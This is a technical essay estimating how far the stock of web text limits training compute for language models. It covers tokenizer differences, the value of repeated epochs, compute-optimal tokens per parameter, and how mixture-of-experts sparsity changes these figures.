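Different tokenizers give similar counts on ordinary web pages. Villalobos and colleagues ran three older tokenizers on 1,000 pages from RefinedWeb and got averages between 621 and 653 tokens per page. Token counts vary more for code and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer averaged 2.5 characters per token on code, while the later GPT-4 tokenizer averaged 3.8, so the older one needs about 1.5 times as many tokens for the same code. Even the GPT-4 tokenizer averaged only 2.25 characters per token on mathematics problems, about half its average on web pages.

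Newer tokenizers can also change the token count for ordinary text. The tokenizer in *Motif 3* can combine several words into one token. It encodes the model's training text as 12.5 trillion tokens, while any of the recent open tokenizers its developers compared would produce at least 20% more, or over 15 trillion.

A tokenizer that fits 20% more text into each token would reduce the indexed web from 510 trillion tokens to 425 trillion without changing the text, and would lower the ceiling for unfiltered text from 7.8e28 to 5.4e28 FLOP. Part of this drop is an error, because the calculation still uses a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from experiments with a different tokenizer. If the best model size for a given body of text stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 17 and the ceiling would be 6.5e28 FLOP. The remaining drop is real, because the model would process the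 same text in fewer tokens.

Tokens are therefore a consistent enough unit for an estimate with several-fold uncertainty, but they are too imprecise for comparing two training sets that differ in size by 10% or 20% unless the developers used the same tokenizer.

### The quality of text at the same compute

Even an exact count of usable tokens would not determine how good a model could be trained on them. In the experiment that Patel and Han published in September 2026, better datasets gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better model designs, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on much larger crawls, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

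The models could not be compared by loss because each dataset has its own level of difficulty, so the comparison used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Adding the effects of dataset and design explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent.

These gains came from better text rather than more text. A compute-optimal run of 1e19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 dataset would have been large enough.

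Patel and Han give reasons why better data may matter less for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so poor pages take up room that better ones could have used. A large model may be able to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which can do more harm than accepting a lower average quality. They add that the figures of 12 and 3.7 may understate the value of better model designs, since many of these designs made large training runs possible.

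Developers near the ceiling would have to weigh quality against quantity. Keeping 10% of the web instead of 40% leaves a quarter as much text and lowers the single-pass ceiling by a factor of 16. To produce an equally good model, the stricter filter would have to make each FLOP about 16 times as effective. Six years of progress in public datasets made each FLOP 12 times as effective in small models, and that gain came from better text extraction and wider crawls as well as stricter filters. A fairly permissive filter is probably better for a run large enough to use most of the web.

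## What repeated text is worth

The familiar ceiling of 5e28 FLOP assumes several passes over the usable text, so it depends on how much a model gains from each additional pass. Until 2023 most large language models were trained on a single pass over their text, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much less a model gains from repeated text than from new text, and Villalobos and colleagues based their adjustment for repetition on that work.

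### Four epochs at little cost

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. The text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They made each smaller training set a subset of the larger ones, which minimized differences in the choice of text, and shuffled the text after each epoch.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" isolates the effect of repetition by fixing the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varying how many of those tokens are unique. In the largest comparison, two models of 8.7 billion parameters were trained, one on 178 billion unique tokens seen once and the other on 44 billion unique tokens repeated four times. The second model's validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) was only 0.5% higher. Much heavier repetition was more harmful,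 and in some runs of 44 epochs the loss on new text started to rise midway through training.

Scores on language tasks followed the same pattern. Models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens in total, did about equally well on 19 tasks when training made up to about four passes over the text, but scores fell with more passes.

The experiments also support fairly strict filtering when the raw text is noisy. Muennighoff and colleagues took a 178-billion-token set, kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best, and trained on that quarter for almost two epochs. This improved the task scores, but removing passages that overlapped with others and repeating the remaining 21 billion tokens four times did not.

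### The effective-data formula

Suppose that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. The total value of all the passes is then

U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …]

with one term for each epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced this sum with a smooth approximation:

effective stock = U + U·r(1 − exp(−k/r))

Here U is the unique stock, k is the number of epochs after the first, and r is the constant (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 of the paper's runs gave r of about 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

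For four epochs, k is 3 and exp(−3/15.4) is 0.823. The effective stock is U × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177), or about 3.7U, so four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. For 16 epochs, k is 15 and the same calculation gives 10.6U. A token in the sixteenth pass is worth only 38% of a fresh one. Forty epochs give 15.2U, and the effective stock cannot exceed 16.4U with any number of epochs.

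The limit of 16.4 is much less certain than the value of the first few epochs. In an appendix, Muennighoff and colleagues compare several versions of their law on the same 182 runs. The standard version discounts both repeated text and surplus parameters, and it explains 78% of the variation in loss. A version that discounts only the text explains 74%, but its r is 2.9, which puts the limit at 3.9 fresh passes. A version that uses the original sum instead of the approximation explains 81% and puts the limit at about 96. Under the three versions, four epochs are worth 3.7, 2.9 and 3.9 fresh passes respectively, so the estimates differ by a third at four epochs and by a factor of 25 at the limit.

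The fit also left out runs in which extra epochs or parameters clearly made the model worse. The formula cannot describe such runs, because the effective stock never falls as k rises.

### Why Villalobos and colleagues stopped at five

Villalobos and colleagues first put the maximum gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times the unique stock. These limits are close to the fitted values of r, 2.9 and 15.4. They then lowered the upper limit to 5 because they judged that a gain of 15 would require a very inefficient training run with many epochs, while developers typically used one to four.

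The cap is therefore a judgment about how much developers would be willing to repeat data. By the formula, a fivefold gain takes about 5.6 epochs. If the formula still holds at 16 epochs, a developer willing to train for that many would have an effective stock 2.1 times as large as the cap allows and a compute ceiling about 4.5 times as high.

### Three ways to count the compute

When text is repeated, "the compute that the stock allows" can mean three different quantities. With a unique stock of 100 trillion tokens and a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass supports a 5-trillion-parameter model and takes 3e27 FLOP. Over 16 epochs, the model processes 1,600 trillion tokens, which are worth about 1,058 trillion fresh ones.

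A compute-optimal run on 1,058 trillion fresh tokens would use 0.3 × (1.058e15)², or 3.4e29 FLOP. This is the equivalent fresh-data compute, and it is about 112 times the single-pass ceiling. It describes how good the model trained on repeated text is, but not how much compute the developer uses to train it.

A developer who matches the model to the effective stock chooses 1,058 trillion ÷ 20, or about 53 trillion, parameters. Training must still process all 1,600 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 5.3e13 × 1.6e15, or 5.1e29 FLOP, about 170 times the single-pass ceiling. This is about 50% more compute than training a model of the same quality on 1,058 trillion fresh tokens would take.

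A developer could instead size the model for all the tokens it reads, including repeats. The model would then have 80 trillion parameters and take 7.7e29 FLOP to train, 256 times the single-pass ceiling.

The table gives all three quantities as multiples of the single-pass ceiling.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Equivalent fresh-data compute | FLOP spent, model sized to effective stock | FLOP spent, model sized to all tokens read |
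|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 16 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 44 | 53 | 64 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 112 | 170 | 256 |

At four epochs over 100 trillion tokens, the three figures are 4.2e28, 4.5e28 and 4.8e28 FLOP, a spread of about 15%, which is negligible beside the uncertainty in the stock. Four passes over that much usable text are therefore almost enough for the familiar 5e28 FLOP. At 16 epochs, the largest figure is 2.3 times the smallest, and quoting a 256-fold gain from repetition would greatly exaggerate it. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* assumes 20 epochs, which by the formula are worth only about 11.9 passes over fresh text.

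These calculations simplify the law by discounting repeated text but counting every parameter in full. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount surplus parameters, reasoning that a much larger model has little more to learn from the same text. Their parameter formula has the same form, but it uses the compute-optimal model for one pass as the base and a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. In the 16-epoch example, the base is 5 trillion parameters, and the model's 53 trillion parameters count as only 27 trillion. With both discounts, the result matches a fresh-data run of about 55 times the single-pass ceiling, rather than 112. At four epochs, the parameter discount only lowers the multiple from 13.9 to 11.6.

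### Measuring a repeat's value directly

Muennighoff and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a law fitted to all their runs together. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, read it from measured losses instead. For each model size, they trained a series of models for one epoch on increasing amounts of fresh text, which gave a curve of loss against tokens. For each repeated run, they then looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. If that amount is F, the average value of a repeated token is

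(F − U)/(D − U)

The value is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. In one run outside the main experiment, a 59-million-parameter model was trained on 25 billion tokens twice and did as well as it would have on about 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore worth about 21.2 billion fresh tokens, which gives a value of 0.85.

The main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. At every budget, the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text, close to the 0.97 that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula gives.

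Later epochs lost value much faster than the formula implies. Chai and Xiong found that the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text after about

2.7(D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter this is about 5.5 epochs, and the measured values for budgets up to that level were slightly lower, between 4.0 and 5.3. At 300 tokens per parameter it is about 10.6. With r at 15.4, the average repeat would not fall to half value until about 25 epochs.

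If the average repeat is worth half as much as fresh text at 5.5 epochs, the whole run is worth 1 + 4.5/2, or 3.25 fresh passes, rather than the 4.9 the formula gives. For 100 trillion unique tokens, that lowers the equivalent fresh-data compute from 7.2e28 to 3.2e28 FLOP. The fivefold gain that Villalobos and colleagues allow would also be too high.

Sixteen epochs look worse still. All 15 of the 16-epoch runs with 20 or fewer tokens per parameter used small models and ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

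Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depends mainly on the ratio (R − 1)N/U, which is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues had used the same ratio earlier in 2026. At 20 training tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's fit gives a penalty of about 0.01 bits per byte for four epochs, on losses of around 1 bit per byte. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that repeating data for four epochs raises loss only slightly. For 16 epochs the penalty is about 0.29 bits per byte, roughly 25 times as large.

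Two features of the experiment limit how far these results carry over. First, Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, a common technique that makes memorization harder by shrinking the parameters slightly at each training step. Other groups have found that it reduces the harm from repetition. Second, the value of a repeat is hard to measure when a model already has plenty of text, because more text then hardly changes the loss. In the 59-million-parameter example, an error of 0.002 bits per byte in the loss could change the estimated value from 0.85 to anything between 0.63 and 1.12.

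### The order and choice of repeats

The order in which text is repeated can change a model's loss, even when model size, unique text and number of epochs stay the same. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 million to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens in three orders. Going through the whole text before repeating any of it gave good results, and shuffling its parts between epochs changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each part several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The effective-data formula gives the same stock for all three orders, so it applies only to well-spaced repeats.

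Spreading repeats over more of the text also helps. One comparison tested two arrangements with the same amounts of unique and repeated text. In the first, half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model read twice. In the second, a third came from a smaller subset that it read four times, and the loss was slightly higher, by 0.004 bits per byte.

Repetition harms models trained on computer code more than models trained on prose. After 16 epochs on 200 million tokens of code from GitHub, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of a model trained on books did not rise. Chai and Xiong link this to entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are, because models trained on less varied sources did worse under heavy repetition.

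Developers can repeat some kinds of text more than others. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the training text and filled the rest of the budget with fresh text, the penalty was about a quarter of what their whole-corpus formula predicts. A developer could therefore repeat books more often than code in a large run, and use the lowest-quality web pages only once. Calculations of the ceiling instead apply the same number of epochs to the whole stock.

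Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass can also reduce the harm from repetition. In a 45-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but made the model slightly worse at four epochs or fewer.

### Whether larger models gain less

A single value of r for every model may be the weakest assumption in the effective-data formula. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus repeats. They kept the shape of the formula but let r vary with the size of the model and the amount of text:

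r = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

K is a constant of about 56,000. Both exponents are negative, so repetition is worth less for larger models and for models with more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, r is about 19 for a model of 14 million parameters and 4 for one of 600 million. Using a constant r instead raised the prediction error on left-out runs by about 40%.

Qin and colleagues extrapolate that four epochs is a good choice only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on a compute-optimal amount of text, and that larger models should use fewer. Extended to 5 trillion parameters, their equation gives an r of only 0.1. No amount of repetition could then make 100 trillion tokens worth more than 110 trillion, and the ceiling would be about 3.6e27 FLOP instead of 4.2e28.

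That calculation applies the equation to a model more than 8,000 times as large as any they trained, and the exponent for model size has a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to −0.35. The law's errors are also large compared with the effect of repeating text. When Qin and colleagues fitted it to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. Training on the same text for four epochs, instead of on new text, raised the loss of Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model by 0.5%.

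Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, with repeats worth more to models that had more tokens per parameter. Unlike them, Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens in this ratio, but that doesn't explain the conflict, because for a given number of epochs one ratio is a fixed multiple of the other.

Chai and Xiong suggest two explanations, and the first is the method Qin and colleagues used. Qin and colleagues fitted a law to the losses, then solved it for the amount of fresh text that each repeated run was worth. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the fitted loss causes a large error in that amount. Chai and Xiong tried the same procedure on their own runs and found no consistent trend, although the measured curves showed a clear rise. A law of this kind also cannot describe a repeated run that ends worse than a single pass, which happened in about a quarter of the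 runs they could check. Such a law fitted their results with a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for a law that adds a separate penalty for repetition.

Their other explanation is weight decay. Qin and colleagues tuned it, going as high as 1.6, and found that heavy repetition required much more of it, especially in small models. Chai and Xiong used none. They measured their lowest values in runs with many epochs and few tokens per parameter, where memorization probably does the most harm, so tuned weight decay might have raised those values and weakened the trend. Measuring the value from fresh-data curves, with weight decay tuned for every run, would separate the two explanations, but neither group did this.

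The effect of model size on the value of repeated text matters more for the ceiling than this dispute, because compute-optimal runs keep tokens per parameter roughly constant as models grow. Results on this also differ. Chai and Xiong found that the number of epochs at which repeats fall to half value barely changed between 23 million and 361 million parameters when tokens per parameter stayed the same. If that continued to 5 trillion parameters, repetition would raise the single-pass ceiling about tenfold, whereas Qin and colleagues' equation gives an increase of a fifth.

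### A law with a separate term for overfitting

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, do without an effective stock. They count all the tokens a model reads in one term and the unique tokens in another:

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

The first two terms of h have the same roles as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the second term counts a repeated token as much as a new one. The third term represents overfitting, the tendency of a large model to memorize a small text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. It grows with model size and shrinks only with more unique text, so extra epochs cannot reduce it. L₀ is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability, and the second formula keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀.

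Bryant and Liu refitted this law and the effective-data law to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, holding back about a tenth of the runs to test the fits. When they held back the runs with the most compute, the typical error was 6.0% for their law and 8.3% for the effective-data law. When they held back those with the most unique text, it was 4.6% and 6.9%. Their own language experiments gave mixed results. When they held back the runs with the most compute from those experiments, the error was 18.3% for their law and 7.9% for the effective-data law.

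A scaling law with a lower average error is not always more accurate for a few epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' largest comparison trained models with 8.7 billion parameters for either one epoch or four, and the measured penalty for four epochs was 0.5%. Their own law, with the discount for surplus parameters, gives about 0.7%. Bryant and Liu's fitted constants give about 2.6%, and Qin and colleagues' give about 2%, although Qin and colleagues fitted theirs to a different collection of text. On this evidence, the effective-data law is still the best guide for around four epochs, but it is much less reliable at 16, where Chai and Xiong found that repetition did harm.

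### The size of the experiments

All of this work used far less text than a training run near the ceiling would. The table compares a corpus of 100 trillion tokens with the largest dataset that each group repeated.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Largest repeated text (tokens) | How many times larger 100 trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 88 billion | 1,100 |
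| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | about 54 billion | 1,900 |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | up to 30 billion | 3,300 |
| Bryant and Liu, own language runs | 28.8 million | 500 million | 200,000 |

The largest model was not always trained on the largest dataset. Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on repeats of only 1 billion tokens.

The gap in model size is even wider. A run of four epochs over 100 trillion tokens would need about 19 trillion parameters to match its effective stock, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest model in the table. At that scale, an effect too weak to notice in the experiments can become important. Chai and Xiong tried adding a factor of N^0.04 to their formula for the half-value point, and it barely changed the fit, but it would raise the number of epochs by nearly half between 361 million and 5 trillion parameters.

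## How many tokens each parameter needs

The last of the four inputs is the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. The usual figure of 20 comes from experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues that used about seven orders of magnitude less compute than a 5e28 FLOP run, so using it at the ceiling means assuming that the best ratio hardly changes over that range.

### Three estimates of the same ratio

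Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded the loss throughout every run. They found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of those runs.

The second method fitted a parabola to the losses from the runs at each of nine fixed compute budgets and took the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget. It then extended the trend through the nine low points to larger budgets.

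The third method used the loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With compute fixed, a model that is 1% larger can read about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the parameter term by about α% and the missing text raises the data term by about β%. At the best split these changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The three methods agree for small models but not for large ones. The table extends the published projections to 400 trillion tokens.

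| Method | Tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters | At 10 trillion parameters | Ceiling for 400 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training curves | 20 | 22 | 4.4e28 |
| Equal-compute runs | 20 | 29 | 3.2e28 |
| Fitted loss formula | 27 | 143 | 8e27 |

The methods put the best model size for Gopher's training compute between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end for Chinchilla, citing its dataset and computational efficiency. Chinchilla's ratio of exactly 20 tokens per parameter was therefore partly a practical choice. A 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have had about 60 tokens per parameter.

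The experiments also explain part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended much less text. During training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss recorded partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. This overstated the loss that a shorter run could reach. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, and found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss.

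### Correcting the fitted formula

The outlier in the table, the fitted loss formula, contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper that shows each run as a colored dot. The dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five whose models were trained on extremely little text for their size.

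The original constants fitted these runs poorly for two reasons. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, and the small average looked like convergence. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

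| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the original constants, 1% more text would lower Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0004 and 1% more parameters would lower it by about 0.0003, which suggests that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the corrected constants, either change would lower the loss by about 0.0003, so Chinchilla was close to the optimum. Besiroglu and colleagues put the recommended ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter before the correction and about 20 after it.

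The correction matters even more for the ceiling. The corrected formula gives about 7e28 FLOP for 400 trillion tokens, almost nine times the 8e27 in the table above, because its best ratio of tokens to parameters falls slowly as compute grows and reaches about 14 at that scale.

The correction also showed how uncertain the formula is. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the optimal number of tokens grows as compute raised to a power between 0.542 and 0.543. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. They estimate the power at 0.49, with an 80% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.51. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) interprets this estimate as 0.5 within statistical error, which implies a constant ratio of tokens to parameters.

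The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends 20 tokens per parameter but still gives the exponents from the uncorrected fit, 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens. Extrapolating to the ceiling with those exponents would not give 20 tokens per parameter.

### What happens if the ratio drifts

Suppose that the optimal number of tokens grows as C^b. If the best ratio is t₀ at some known compute C₀, the ratio at any other compute is

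t = t₀ × (C/C₀)^(2b − 1)

The ratio rises with compute if b is above 0.5 and falls if b is below it. The ceiling for a stock of D tokens is then

C = C₀ × (D/D₀)^(1/b), where D₀ = √(t₀C₀/6)

Compute therefore grows as D^(1/b) instead of D². Small differences in b have large effects because the extrapolation is so long. If it starts from 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP, the ceiling for 400 trillion tokens is 6.7e28 FLOP with b = 0.49 and 3.5e28 FLOP with b = 0.51.

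Published estimates of b differ by much more than 0.01. Meta repeated the equal-compute method for Llama 3, with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP and models of up to 16 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a b of 0.53. Meta's trend, extrapolated to 3.8e25 FLOP, gives 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta based the size of its 405-billion-parameter model on this result. Extending the trend from 3.8e25 FLOP gives a ceiling of 1.6e28 FLOP.

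Meta's published constants are not quite consistent. The printed formula, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, gives only 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP, compared with the published 16.55 trillion, and rounding explains only part of the gap. Used directly, the formula would put the ceiling at 3.7e28 FLOP. The 16.55 trillion figure is the better starting point because a trend through it implies 23 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP, close to the 20 that *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* reads off Meta's chart for that budget, while the printed formula implies only 10.

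DeepSeek's estimate instead implies that the best ratio falls as compute grows. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* cites a b of 0.47 from the company's experiments, which used up to 3e20 FLOP, and calculates a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP. Extrapolating from there, 400 trillion tokens would support 1.4e29 FLOP. The essay also estimates b at about 0.59 from a chart by the AI company Imbue, in which the best ratio rose from about 12 to 28 as compute grew a hundredfold.

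| Estimate | b | Starting point | Tokens per parameter at the ceiling | Ceiling for 400 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue | 0.59 | 28 at 3e21 FLOP | about 330 | 2.9e27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.53 | 41 at 3.8e25 FLOP | 59 | 1.6e28 |
| Constant ratio | 0.50 | 20 at any compute | 20 | 4.8e28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.49 | corrected formula | 14 | 7.0e28 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 20 at 3e21 FLOP | 7 | 1.4e29 |

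The highest ceiling is almost 50 times the lowest, although every row assumes the same stock of text. Without Imbue's estimate, which rests on one reading of a chart, the highest is still nearly nine times the lowest.

Differences in training text probably explain part of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute runs on two other datasets and found a b of 0.50 for the web text in C4 and 0.47 for computer code. Besiroglu and colleagues report that DeepSeek's researchers found that higher-quality text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A run near the ceiling would have to include much of the web's lower-quality text, which could push the ratio above 20.

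The recommended number of tokens also depends on how the scaling law is fitted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, tested choices such as the form of the power law, the measure of error and the optimizer. Every choice it examined changed the fitted law, and therefore the model size and amount of text recommended for a large run.

The best model size may also not follow a power law in compute. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the small, medium and large runs separately, the trends differed, and the best size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute. They concluded that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. If so, the number of tokens needed per parameter would rise with compute, and the ceiling would be lower than 4.8e28 FLOP.

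No published experiment establishes the best ratio of tokens to parameters near 1e28 FLOP, because nobody has compared many model sizes with anything like that much compute. Llama 3.1 405B does not establish the best ratio at its own scale either, since Meta would have needed to train several models of different sizes with the same compute to find it. A constant 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable middle value for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but the evidence is consistent with a compute ceiling several times higher or lower.

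### Models that use only some of their parameters

The best ratio is considerably higher for mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. The inactive experts do almost no arithmetic, so the 6 FLOP rule counts only the active parameters. The inactive parameters still hold information that the model can use for other tokens. A developer can therefore add experts to increase the model's capacity with almost no increase in compute per token.

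In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured how the best split between parameters and tokens changes with the share of inactive experts, which they varied from 0% to 98%. They trained models on web pages, code and reference text with budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. For each budget and share, they fitted a curve to the losses to find the best model size, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had done.

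At every budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense model but fewer active ones. Each token therefore took less compute, so they could train on more tokens with the same budget. The table shows the optimum at 3e20 FLOP. The last three columns follow from the 6 FLOP rule.

| Inactive experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Multiple of the dense ratio |
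|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 38 billion | 30 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.81 billion | 6.6 billion | 62 billion | 76 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 0.61 billion | 9.6 billion | 82 billion | 135 | 4.6 |
| 98% | 0.45 billion | 18.8 billion | 110 billion | 243 | 8.2 |

*Slowdown After 2028* summarizes these results as multiples of the number of tokens per parameter a dense model needs. The multiple is about 3 for a model with 1/8 of its parameters active and about 6 for one with 1/32 active. The essay takes the dense ratio to be 40, from Llama 3, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. With 400 trillion tokens, the ceiling is 8e27 FLOP at a ratio of 120 and, as before, 4e27 FLOP at 240.

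Using 40 rather than 20 as the dense ratio accounts for a factor of two in these figures. With a dense ratio of 20, the sparse ratios would be 60 and 120, and the ceilings would be 1.6e28 and 8e27 FLOP. The gap between the sparse ceilings and 4.8e28 FLOP therefore reflects both a higher dense ratio and a penalty for sparsity.

The multiples agree fairly well with the measurements, but Abnar and colleagues report the share of experts that are inactive, not the share of parameters. The two differ because some parts of the model are always active. With 90% of experts inactive, about one eighth of the parameters were active, and the multiple was between 1.9 and 3.7, depending on the compute budget. With 98% of experts inactive, between 1/41 and 1/33 of the parameters were active, and the multiple rose from 4.7 at 3e19 FLOP to 8.2 at 3e20 FLOP.

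That rise came mostly from a fall in the dense models' best ratio, from 46 at 3e19 FLOP to 30 at 3e20 and 20 at 1e21. The best ratio with 98% of experts inactive stayed between 217 and 243. These small-scale results directly support the figure of 240 for very sparse models, whatever the right dense ratio is. The figure of 120 looks somewhat high, since the models with one eighth of their parameters active did best at 74 to 101 tokens per active parameter. A constant ratio in that range would put the ceiling for 400 trillion tokens at about 1e28 FLOP.

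These budgets are even smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and extrapolating from them is risky. Abnar and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, leaving out the sparsest models, and then used it to predict those models' losses. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting but only 68% in the runs left out.

### Newer results for sparse models

A larger set of experiments from Amazon, reported in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), showed the same three trends that Abnar and colleagues found. As sparsity increased, the best total size went up, the best active size went down, and the loss fell. The models had 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, with 50% to 98% of their parameters inactive.

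Their final formula for the loss, with rounded constants, is

L = 0.313 + 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951)

N is the total number of parameters, S is the share of them that are inactive, and G measures how finely the designers divide each layer into experts. With G set to 4 and 3e20 FLOP of training compute, the predicted loss is lowest at about 140 tokens per active parameter when half the parameters are inactive, 360 when 90% are inactive, and 530 when 95% are inactive.

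These ratios are four to five times as high as Abnar and colleagues' at similar sparsity, but both sets rise by a similar factor as sparsity increases. Raising the inactive share from 50% to 95% multiplies the tokens needed per active parameter by 3.9 in Sarkar and colleagues' formula and by 4.6 in Abnar and colleagues' measurements, which count experts instead of parameters.

The formula also implies that the ratio falls steeply as compute grows. At a fixed sparsity, the optimal number of tokens grows roughly as compute to the power 0.105/(0.105 + 0.207), or 0.34. This would put the ceiling for 400 trillion tokens above 1e30 FLOP, with less than one token per active parameter, which is not a credible forecast. Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine only two of the constants individually, and that the others can offset one another without worsening the fit. Such a formula can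 match the experiments and still be useless far outside their range. Ceilings of 4e27 or 8e27 FLOP for sparse models instead assume that small-scale ratios stay the same at larger scales, which is also untested.

If FLOP were the only limit, developers would make their models as sparse as they could. Sarkar and colleagues found that the loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, so their results set no obvious upper bound on the ratio. Hardware does limit it, because inactive parameters still take up memory and the chips must exchange data to send each token to its experts. A very sparse model therefore uses less of the chips' peak speed.

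Sarkar and colleagues estimated the effect for four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. Above 96% sparsity, the servers could no longer deliver the 3.3e21 FLOP that the formula required. Once the calculation included hardware speed, the best model was less sparse than the 98.5% that was optimal under the FLOP budget alone, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower. Memory and communication limits therefore also restrict how far sparsity can lower the text ceiling.

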